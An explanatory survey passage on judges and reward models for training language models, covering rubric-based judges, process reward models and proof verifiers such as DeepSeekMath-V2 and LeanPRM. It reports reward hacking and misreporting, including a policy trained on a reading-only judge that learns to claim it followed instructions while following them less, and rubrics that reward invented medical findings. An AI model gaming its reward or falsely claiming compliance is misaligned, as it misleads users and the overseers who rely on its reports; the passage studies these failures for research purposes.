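The second part is always less than 1, so good writing can't make up for breaking a rule. An answer that meets three hard rules and averages 10 on the principles scores 3.10, while one that meets two and averages 100 scores 2.99.

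In one example, a user asked for a college recommendation that used the letter p at least 15 times. One answer used it 16 times and the other 13. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and chose the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a reward model that can only read, had the same rule but chose the second answer every time. Neither answer named a college, which shows how little a mechanical check may cover.

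On tests where a reward model must pick the better of two answers, ReVeR averaged 69.1%, against 66.3% for the larger Rubric-ARM. Its lead was widest on instruction following. On one set of knowledge questions, ReVeR scored 64.4%, while a model eight times its size that judges by reading alone scored 69.5%. This is unsurprising, because ReVeR uses Python to check answers, and Python can't look up facts.

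The model that ReVeR started from averaged only 57.0% with the same procedure and Python interpreter, so access to Python was not enough by itself. It improved after training on about 30,000 rubrics and 61,000 judgements by a stronger model. Averaging five judgements per answer raised ReVeR's accuracy further, from 69.1% to 73.8%, but judging then took about five times as much computing.

Liu and Wang also used these reward models to train a policy with GRPO. Its average score on instruction-following and chat tests rose from 53.9 to 57.4 with ReVeR's rewards but fell to 51.8 with Rubric-ARM's. On a test with 541 prompts, 56 answers from the policy trained with Rubric-ARM explicitly claimed to follow the instructions, compared with one before training. The share of all its answers that followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

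A policy can't change a program's word count by claiming to have complied, and the policies trained on ReVeR made at most two such claims. But training on a reading-only judge doesn't always lead to frequent claims of compliance. A policy trained on Rubric-RM, another reading-only judge, made only one and improved slightly, to 55.1. Rubric-RM had been less accurate than Rubric-ARM on the fixed tests, so accuracy on those tests did not predict which judge would be the better reward.

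Running code can also matter when preparing training data. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) created programming conversations to train a small model. They normally ran solutions against tests to find problems that were hard for that model but solvable for a stronger one. When an AI judge replaced the tests and compared the solutions with a correct one, the trained model averaged 25.0 instead of 34.0, compared with 21.0 before training. On ordinary contest problems, the model trained with the judge's selections scored 28.0, down from 36.8 before training.

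### Marking against experts' criteria

No program can test whether a medical answer is safe and complete. HealthBench (medical tasks) and ProfBench (professional tasks) instead provide criteria written by experts, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) used expert rubrics from both sets. Its judge sees only the answer and one criterion, without the original question, and marks the answer against that criterion three times. In the paper's tests, the judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of experts who applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

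Part of the reason is that an expert's criterion can contain the outside fact the judge needs. A judge can check "The answer gives a dose of 300 mg" just by reading the answer, but it would have to search for the right dose to check "The answer gives the correct dose." Agreement on such criteria is therefore weak evidence that the judge could assess a medical answer without them.

A judge can agree with experts on most of a rubric's criteria and still get an answer's score badly wrong, because some criteria have much more weight than others. Tkachenko and colleagues score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. In the rubrics that their own method generates, critical criteria have a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. If a rubric has one critical, two major and one minor criterion, the weights total 12, and an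 answer that meets all but the critical one should score 7/12, or 0.58. If the judge wrongly accepts the critical one as well, the score rises to 1, whereas a mistake on the minor one would change it by only 0.08.

Writing good criteria seems harder for AI than applying them. Liu and Wang compared AI-written rubrics with ones that experts derived from the same instructions. The best rubric-writing model covered only 31% of the experts' criteria for chat questions and 47% for instruction following. Further training to predict people's preferences raised its average accuracy in choosing between answers from 68.1% to 69.1%, but its coverage fell to 27% and 39%. After this training, its rubrics omitted some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities such as accuracy.

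Tkachenko and colleagues look for rubric criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. They collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and remove any criterion that the weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than the stronger model's. They also generate deliberately bad answers to find faults that the rubric misses. The resulting rubrics' rankings of answers agreed with those of expert rubrics 9% more than the best rival method's did. However, a stronger model's answers may also be longer or more polished, and a criterion that rewards polish would pass the same filter.

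### Research reports

Criteria are especially hard to choose for long research reports. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), judges picked the best of two to four reports on the same question, or ranked them. The reports in each group had similar lengths, so a judge couldn't do well just by choosing the longest. AI judges with detailed rubrics for each question supplied the reference ranking, and people with a PhD or studying for one removed cases where they completely disagreed. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a judge without the rubric reaches the same verdict as a judge with it.

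GPT-4.1 chose the better of two reports in 91.9% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 81.9%. The best reward model that outputs only a number was right in 68.1%. But GPT-4.1 picked the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 91.3% of the time. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on larger groups. Changing the order of the reports could also shift a judge's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points.

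On pairs of reports, judges' accuracy was 24.8 points lower on average when they scored each report separately than when they compared the two directly. Many reports got exactly 80 or 85, which produced ties between reports of different quality. Ties matter in group-relative training because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. Detailed rubrics or expected scores could reduce ties, while direct comparison would require a way to turn choices into rewards.

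Liu and colleagues examined 52 cases in which at least two of three judges chose the wrong report. In 33 of them, the judges had relied on qualities that the rubric didn't ask for. Three less common errors accounted for about four cases each:

- The judge lacked up-to-date knowledge and treated a true fact as an invention.
- It overlooked missing or fictional references, often in reports full of precise numbers.
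- It mistook length, neat structure or formatting for good content.

A search tool could help with the first two, but not with a judge that looks for the wrong qualities. In one case, the reports discussed training small models through reinforcement learning or through distillation, where the small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. One report did so and scored 0.556, while the other concentrated on evidence about reinforcement learning and scored 0.333. All three judges preferred the lower-scoring report.

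Without the rubric, the judges could not determine that this explanation carried the most weight. Another expert might have weighted the points differently, so some of the 33 cases may be disagreements about priorities rather than failures to read carefully.

### Expert writing and AI writing

Li and colleagues at Meta found a more one-sided error in tests of academic writing. They took high-quality papers, removed a section such as the abstract or introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as writers and judges. Each judge saw the two versions in both orders, so a bias toward the first version couldn't decide the result.

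The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. With rubrics from a standard AI-written prompt, the AI section scored higher every time.

These figures rest on the assumption that the published section is always better. Some replacements may have been improvements, but that is unlikely to explain why the rubrics never favoured an expert. Li and colleagues traced the result to the rubrics' content: they listed claims, methods and results from across the paper, so a section scored well if it read like a summary of the whole paper. Expert authors lost marks for details they had deliberately left out, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to include more of those details.

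To correct the bias, the team had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that expert sections would score higher than AI-written ones. A first test used 52 sections, with eight papers for revising the instructions and five for checking the result. On those five papers, the expert sections went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76.

The team told the model to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". But a rubric could still widen it by rewarding habits that are common in human writing but have little to do with quality. Testing on new papers wouldn't expose this, because their human authors would have the same habits. People would need to judge whether the higher-scoring sections are really better.

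There is little evidence from people so far. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about Meta's announcement, reports 38 human judgements. In 18 of them, the researchers rated sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the model trained with the new rubrics to its untrained version 16 times. In the other 20, readers of short stories preferred the trained model 19 times.

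Those margins are large enough to suggest that the training improved the model's writing. But all 38 judgements compared two versions of the same AI model, so they don't test whether the new rubrics match people's judgements when one of the texts is by an expert.

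## Training experiments that turn scored proofs into a reward

Researchers first rewarded language models for their reasoning on grade-school word problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for training a process reward model. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels. Labels on that scale are expensive, so in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated them automatically by having a model finish a solution eight times from a given step and counting how often it reached the known answer. These labels are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one.

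In the earliest of these experiments, having a reward model mattered more than the kind of label. Uesato and colleagues counted how many solutions with the right final answer contained a faulty step. Training on final answers alone, with a majority vote to choose the answer, left faults in 12% to 20% of these solutions. When a reward model guided training and chose the answer, the share fell to 3.8% with step labels and 3.4% with final-answer labels. These two figures are too imprecise to show which kind of label worked better, since the 3.4% could be anywhere from 0 to 6.8% depending on the rater.

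The automatic labels are noisy because the eight continuations estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer after a step, which can differ from whether the step itself was right. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time after a wrong step, because it occasionally notices the error, and also 10% of the time after a correct step in a very hard problem. The simplest version of the method labels a step correct if any of its eight continuations succeeds, so both steps have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labeled correct.

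Rewards based on such labels still helped in training. In *Math-Shepherd*, they raised one small policy's score on a set of contest problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a reward model trained on final answers raised it to 31.3%.

Continuation-based labels did much worse when the task was to find errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step. The reward model reached a first-error F1 of 40.1 when trained on 860,000 samples with continuation-based labels, 46.5 when an AI judge labelled the same solutions, and 56.5 with only 264,000 human-labelled samples. The order reversed when the reward models had to pick one of eight solutions and only the final answer counted. Continuation-based labels then scored 65.9%, AI-judge labels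 65.3% and human labels 64.9%, all below a majority vote (66.2%). These results would fit if continuation-based labels teach a model to predict success and human labels teach it to check steps.

The same team then kept only the solutions where the continuations and the AI judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the solutions, and training on them worked about as well as training on all of the AI judge's labels.

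*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that automatic step labels based on continuations change with the model that finishes the solution, although a step's correctness doesn't. Correcting these labels improves F1 by up to 27 points. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) bases its labels on how confidently a mixture-of-experts model chooses which few of its many sub-networks process each token. More confident choices give a step a higher score. Whatever the source of the labels, a policy may learn to exploit errors in the step scores, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

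### A reward model that must justify its marks

Continuation labels need an answer key, so they don't work for proofs. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek scored each proof as a whole. They took 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about contest mathematics. The model's first proofs tended to be short and faulty, so the team had it revise them several times before experts gave a sample of the proofs marks of 1, 0.5 or 0. A proof that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result to get a 1.

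The reward model's original reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's mark and s′ the predicted one. To stop it from inventing faults, the team multiplied this by m, the score that the meta-verifier (the model that checks fault reports) gives the report:

reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Suppose the expert gave a proof a score of 0.5. A report that predicts 0.5 because of an invented fault used to receive a reward of 1. It now receives 0 if the meta-verifier detects that the fault is invented. A report that finds the real fault but predicts a score of 0 receives a reward of at most 0.5.

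After this change, the average quality score of the reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted marks stayed the same. The meta-verifier gave those scores, and the reward model had just been trained to get high scores from it. Some of the rise may therefore come from reports that score higher without being more truthful. Expert marks for the new reports would settle this, but the paper doesn't give any.

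The unchanged accuracy suggests that meta-verification doesn't improve the reward for a single proof. Its benefit is better reports, which DeepSeek uses to revise proofs and label new ones.

### Rewarding the policy for admitting faults

When the team asked the policy to write a proof and check it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the reward model easily found flaws. They therefore trained the policy to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. If s is now the reward model's score for the proof, s′ the policy's own score and m the meta-verification score of the self-assessment, the policy earns

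0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

as long as the answer has the right format. The table works this out for six cases.

| Reward model's score | Policy's own score | Quality of self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

With these weights, a better proof always earns more than a worse one, however well the policy assesses either. The policy can also learn from problems it can't solve. If four proofs all fail and only one comes with an honest assessment, the average reward is 0.06. The answer with the honest assessment gets an advantage of +0.18, and the other three get −0.06 each. If only the proof were rewarded, all four advantages would be zero.

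The weakness is that s comes from the reward model, not an expert. If the reward model misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, a policy that reports the error and gives itself a 0 earns 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect can earn 1. In such cases, training teaches the policy to miss the same errors as the reward model. The policy's prompt contains the marking criteria and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", which is true only of errors that the reward model can find.

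The two models are also similar, because in each round DeepSeek trained the reward model first and then started the policy from a copy of it. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that such similarity makes a verifier easier to fool. DeepSeek's design relies on fresh labels in every round to correct the reward model's new blind spots.

### Automatic labelling worked through on one proof

The automatic procedure grew out of an effort to help human labellers by giving them several AI reports on each proof. The team noticed that confirming a reported fault was easier than finding one, and in the last two rounds models did both. The procedure has three settings: n reports on each proof, m meta-verification votes on each report that finds a fault, and k confirmed reports needed for a low score. The paper doesn't give their values, but an illustrative choice would be n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2.

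Suppose five of the eight reports on a proof list no errors. One scores it 0.5 because it skips a case, and two score it 0 because a step divides by a number that could be zero. Each of these three reports is put to five votes and stands if at least three confirm its findings. Labeling the proof takes 23 model runs, eight for the reports and 15 for the votes.

| Reports of 0 that stand | Report of 0.5 | Result |
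|---|---|---|
| Both | Stands or falls | The proof gets 0 |
| One | Stands or falls | Discarded or sent to an expert |
| Neither | Stands | Discarded or sent to an expert |
| Neither | Falls | The proof gets 1 |

In the third case the proof doesn't get 0.5, because the rule counts only reports that give the lowest score. It can't get 1 either, because the votes confirmed a fault.

The accuracy of the label depends heavily on the number of reports. Suppose the division by zero is a real error, each report has an independent 20% chance of finding it, there are no false alarms and the votes are always right. With eight reports, the proof is correctly labelled 0 about 50% of the time, goes to an expert or is discarded 34% of the time, and is wrongly labelled 1 about 17% of the time. With 32 reports, it gets the correct label more than 99% of the time, though extra reports don't help with errors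 that they all miss.

Shao and colleagues give no figure for how closely the automatic labels matched experts' judgements. Discarding unclear proofs also has a drawback, because a proof on which the reports conflict is probably hard for the reward model to score, and the model could learn a lot from it.

### Which contest results experts marked

Experts marked the proofs for the best-known results, while DeepSeek's own reward model marked the rest.

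| Test | Problems | Marked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 6 | Experts | 5 solved, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | Experts | 4 solved and part of another, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 12 | Experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | Experts | Ahead of Google's olympiad system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
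| Problems at the level of China's school league | 91 | Reward model | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields |
| IMO shortlist 2024 | 31 | Reward model | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The last two results are weak evidence. The policy was trained to score well on this reward model, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not, so the comparison favours DeepSeek. On the shortlist problems, the proofs that the policy rated highest also scored well above its average. This shows that the policy's marks agree with the reward model's, as training intended, but both sets of marks could be wrong.

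In the three contests, the system began with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 assessments of each proof. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, which could produce about 8,000 candidates, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. Experts saw only the highest-scoring proof. This made the contests a hard test, because the search would have favoured wrong proofs that the judge scored highly if the policy had learned to write them. Experts fully accepted the proofs for 20 of the 24 problems, and all 20 had passed every assessment. On the other four, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

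So the judge remained reliable under strong selection on contest problems, but the test covered only 24 problems, and errors in research mathematics may be subtler. It's also unclear which part of the training mattered, because Shao and colleagues don't report training a policy without meta-verification or without the reward for self-assessment.

At the 2026 IMO, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) scored 42 out of 42, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The year before, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35, equivalent to the five problems DeepSeek solved. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu submitted its solutions to the contest's organisers for marking, and that only seven of the 666 human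 contestants had perfect scores. Huawei also announced a perfect score, and an American investor reported perfect scores for four other models he had tested himself. The contest can therefore no longer distinguish between the best systems, and a perfect score doesn't show how much of the progress came from training on scored proofs.

### Choosing a judge by relative marks

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters and needed expert marks at several stages. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems, without any expert marks in the reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem, using the approach of Ma and colleagues, and a small open model marked the proofs against it. Such schemes start from a known solution, whereas DeepSeek's reward model needs only the problem and the proof.

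Qu and colleagues chose the judge by comparing advantages instead of raw marks, because group-relative training uses only advantages. They calculated each advantage by subtracting the average mark for the problem from the solution's mark, then measured the average gap between the judge's advantages and those from the reference marks. The table uses made-up marks for four solutions to one problem to show how comparing advantages can change the choice of judge.

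| Solution | Human mark | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average error in the marks | | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average error relative to the mean | | 0.00 | 1.13 |

Judge B's marks are closer to the human marks overall, but it ranks the third solution above the second, so training would favour the worse proof. Judge A gives every solution one point too many, which makes no difference to training.

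On 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems, this error ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points depending on the prompt. The best prompt told the judge to follow the marking scheme strictly. Model choice mattered much less. On a second set of solutions, gpt-oss-20b had an error of 1.19 and the much larger gpt-oss-120b had an error of 1.16. Adding a reference solution made the judges slightly worse. Ma and colleagues likewise found that a reference solution rarely helps a judge that already has a marking scheme. Qu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-20b because it is fast and cheap.

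They also chose problems to suit group-relative training, removing those that the original model solved at least 70% of the time and those it never solved. With 16 proofs per problem, only 2–3% of the remaining problems had no successful proof. They did not use a penalty for moving too far from the original model, although there is more reason to use one with a learned judge than with an answer key.

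| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With many attempts combined | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, for comparison | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

The first two columns are average marks in percent from Gemini 3 Pro, and the third is the share of correct final answers. On IMO-ProofBench, almost all of the small model's improvement came from imitating DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. Reinforcement learning added only half a point there, but 11.6 points on ProofBench. ProofBench uses the same kind of marking schemes as the training, which may explain part of the difference.

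The ten-point gain in the third column is the most convincing. The training rewarded only proofs, but this test was marked with an answer key, so a well-presented argument could not raise the score. The proof scores are less independent, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the training schemes and supplied the reference marks for the second set of solutions used to choose the judge.

An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. Gemini 3 Pro's marks were occasionally a little too generous, but the evaluator strongly disagreed with them on only one proof, a long calculation with an algebra error and too many gaps. However, gpt-oss-20b supplied the training reward, so comparing the evaluator's marks with its marks, rather than Gemini's, would be a more direct test.

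A model that judges proofs strictly can judge final answers poorly. Qu and colleagues used a DeepSeek procedure in which the policy repeatedly assesses and revises its own solutions. It raised the IMO-ProofBench score from 40 to 54 but lowered the share of correct final answers from 66.3% to 58.3%. The policy replaced solutions that reached the right answer but skipped details with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. The effect depends on the model, since the same procedure raised gpt-oss-20b's share of correct answers from 61.5% to 69.8%.

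### Step labels from a formal proof checker

Both projects rely on language models to decide which proofs are good. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used the proof checker Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. Translating a finished proof into Lean takes expert effort, so they had a model write both versions at once:

1. A Claude model gets a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps, pairing each sentence with a line of Lean code. It gets no feedback from Lean, because it would then correct the mistakes that the researchers want to label.
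2. Lean checks the code. Every step before the first failure counts as correct, and the failed step and everything after it count as incorrect.
3. A second model call decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the code. It gets one attempt to repair faulty code.
4. The researchers keep proofs that pass and proofs with a mathematical error, and delete the Lean code from the training text.

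This gave 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 are correct, with 152,005 step labels and no human labelling. The team used them to train a reward model with 4 billion parameters that reads only ordinary language. Its step labels determined 70% of its reward, and its verdict on the whole proof determined 30%. For flawed proofs, the step part is the share of correct steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the model flags only the final one, its reward is 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65. The reward would be 0.3 if it called every step incorrect and zero if it called every step correct.

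For comparison, the team trained the same model for just as long on the human labels of PRM800K. The tests in the table use different measures, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Before training | Human step labels | Lean step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
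| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs that the team kept out of training, and the model gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. These proofs come from the same source as the training data, so the other four tests are better evidence. Training on the Lean labels gave better results on three of those four, while training on the human labels did better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K.

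The comparison doesn't prove that Lean's labels are better than people's. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with a final answer, while LeanPRM contains proofs, and training on proofs may help a model to judge proofs whoever labels them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to label the same proofs in another way to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the proofs. They also trained a model to solve mathematics problems, and it got better at solving them (from 30.0% to 47.5%) but no better at checking proofs.

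Lean checks code exactly, but the labels on the sentences can be wrong. In a blind check, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Most of the disputed labels came from failures in the formal code, so the team removed every proof whose first failure was of that kind. They kept proofs flagged for the two most common kinds of mathematical error, though Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps of each kind to be sound. Claude may have missed some errors, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these steps are correct and only their code is faulty. The reward model may therefore learn to reject some correct steps.

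They also have not trained a policy on this reward model. In the closest test, it had to choose one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem. It picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the model trained on human labels. That gain is small given its large lead in the table.

### Proofs that four models misjudged together

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested four commercial models on LeanPRM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of Claude (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). The models labelled between 71.7% and 80.3% of the proofs correctly. All four made at least one mistake on 26 of the 200 proofs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such proof. Asking several strong models for a verdict therefore protects against mistakes much less than it would if their errors were independent, even when the models come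 from different companies.

Some of the 26 may be labeling errors, however. One proof has to show that among 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 25, some four multiply to a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes below 25, and each appears in a number either an odd or an even number of times, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 is the claim that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns.

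Lean rejected that step, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues consider the count unjustified. But the argument seems sound on an ordinary reading. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern, so we can set that pair aside and repeat. The gap appears in step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Different pairs can have the same root, since 2 × 18 and 3 × 12 are both 36. The Lean code for step 5 already counts roots, which may be why it failed. Two of the models accepted the whole proof, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected at step 6, and their answer may be better.

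Another of the 26 is clearly a bad proof. It has to show that a sum of functions is zero at two different points, but it stops after 19 steps without producing either one. All four models accepted every step. Each statement may well be true, and the models may have checked them individually without checking whether the proof was finished.

A version of the small reward model trained for longer labelled an average of 29.5% of the 26 proofs correctly, compared with 7.7% before training. It may have learned to catch errors that the larger models miss, or it may only have learned the conventions behind the labels, such as marking the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect. It also failed on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models got right, including one in which it accepted an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Mathematicians would have to mark the 26 proofs to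 establish how many reveal a blind spot that the models share.

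## Training experiments with rubrics and reference answers

A medical answer comes with no proof, so a judge that rewards it needs something to compare it with. Researchers have given judges rubrics and reference answers, and have combined reward models with programs that check a final answer for an exact match. A judge with a rubric can give credit for separate steps, while a judge with a reference answer may check only the conclusion.

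### A weighted rubric as the reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The models received a reference answer for each question and sorted the criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls to avoid. In the simplest version of the method, the reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria, much like Tkachenko and colleagues' score. In training, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9.

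One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man over the first four hours to treat severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction can cause complications. The table shows the rubric applied to two made-up answers. One recommends the full 780 mEq, and the other recommends 150 mEq and explains why but leaves out the calculation.

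| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Mentions that the acidosis calls for caution | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
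| Warns against correcting it too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 | 3.6/5.3 = 0.68 |

Training would rightly favour the second answer, but the first still earns almost half the reward despite recommending five times the reference dose. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, a medical answer is invalid if it misses an essential criterion, yet a weighted sum lets other criteria make up for the miss. If the other answers in the group scored 0.2, group-relative training would make the model more likely to recommend the overdose.

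Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weighted marks for each criterion. They describe fixed weights as brittle. In one test, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights seem to matter less than the list of criteria.

A policy with 7 billion parameters, trained with the overall mark as its reward, scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than one whose judge gave marks without a rubric. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, was up to 7%. Rubrics written for each question worked better than applying the same four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, to every question.

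A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
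| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and writing the rubric from a reference answer added another four points. The doctors' rubrics did no better than the model's, though the one-point gap between them may be chance.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in the main runs and also graded HealthBench. Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria, so the test is partly independent of the training. But if persuasive writing can too easily lead GPT-4o-mini to accept that an answer meets a criterion, a policy could learn to exploit this, which would raise its HealthBench score without improving its answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because the questions are multiple choice, and a persuasive explanation can't make a wrong option count as correct.

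### A rubric built from the model's own answers

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, did without experts' answers altogether:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into a single answer, without seeing the question.
3. The same copy writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the combined answer.
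4. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met.

With n criteria, the reward is

R = (number of criteria met) / n

In the paper's example, a user asks about mildly raised blood pressure. The criteria are to acknowledge the symptoms, suggest changes in diet and exercise, recommend seeing a doctor, avoid a definite diagnosis and use a kind tone. An answer that gives a definite diagnosis but meets the other four criteria gets a reward of 4/5, or 0.8. All criteria count equally, so an answer that fails only on tone would get the same reward.

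The criteria come from the model itself, but the grader, GPT-4o, is an outside model much stronger than the policies it grades. The team also subtracted 1 from the reward of any medical answer longer than 750 tokens, to stop policies from gaining reward by writing longer answers.

The table compares HealthBench scores (from 0 to 1) after training with different rewards. For the third column, the judge decided only whether an answer was equivalent to the combined one.

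| Policy | Before training | Match with the combined answer | Doctors' rubrics | Self-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The self-written rubrics did about as well as the doctors' for two policies and better for the third. Rewarding Llama only for answers equivalent to the reference answer made it worse than it was before training. Two pieces of good medical advice are rarely equivalent, so this all-or-nothing comparison probably gave the policy little to learn from.

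Pooling works when the eight answers contain different mistakes. The team measured this on contest mathematics, where they could check final answers. For two of the models, the combined answer differed from the most common answer on 5–7% of problems and was right in more than 80% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, the combined answer was right although all eight attempts were wrong. As training made the answers more alike, the combined answer improved on them less, and progress stopped. An error that all eight answers share is also likely to end up in the rubric.

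Worse, under one of the published rubrics, the policy earns reward for inventing negative findings in a medical record and loses reward for leaving them out. A user listed a stroke patient's findings and asked for a formal hospital admission note. One criterion requires the note to state that the patient had no chest pain, diabetes or recent falls, although the user had mentioned none of these. GPT-4o can't catch this because it is given only the answer and the criterion, and is told to decide only whether the answer meets the criterion.

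GPT-4o also marked the HealthBench test, using doctors' criteria. In a further experiment, replacing a small Llama judge with a larger one during training raised the final score from 0.48 to 0.54, but another Llama model marked that test. The mathematics results don't have this weakness because they were measured against known answers. The three policies' accuracy rose by 5 to 14 percentage points. The policies trained on the same 500 problems used to test them, though without seeing the answers, so this doesn't show how well they would do on new problems.

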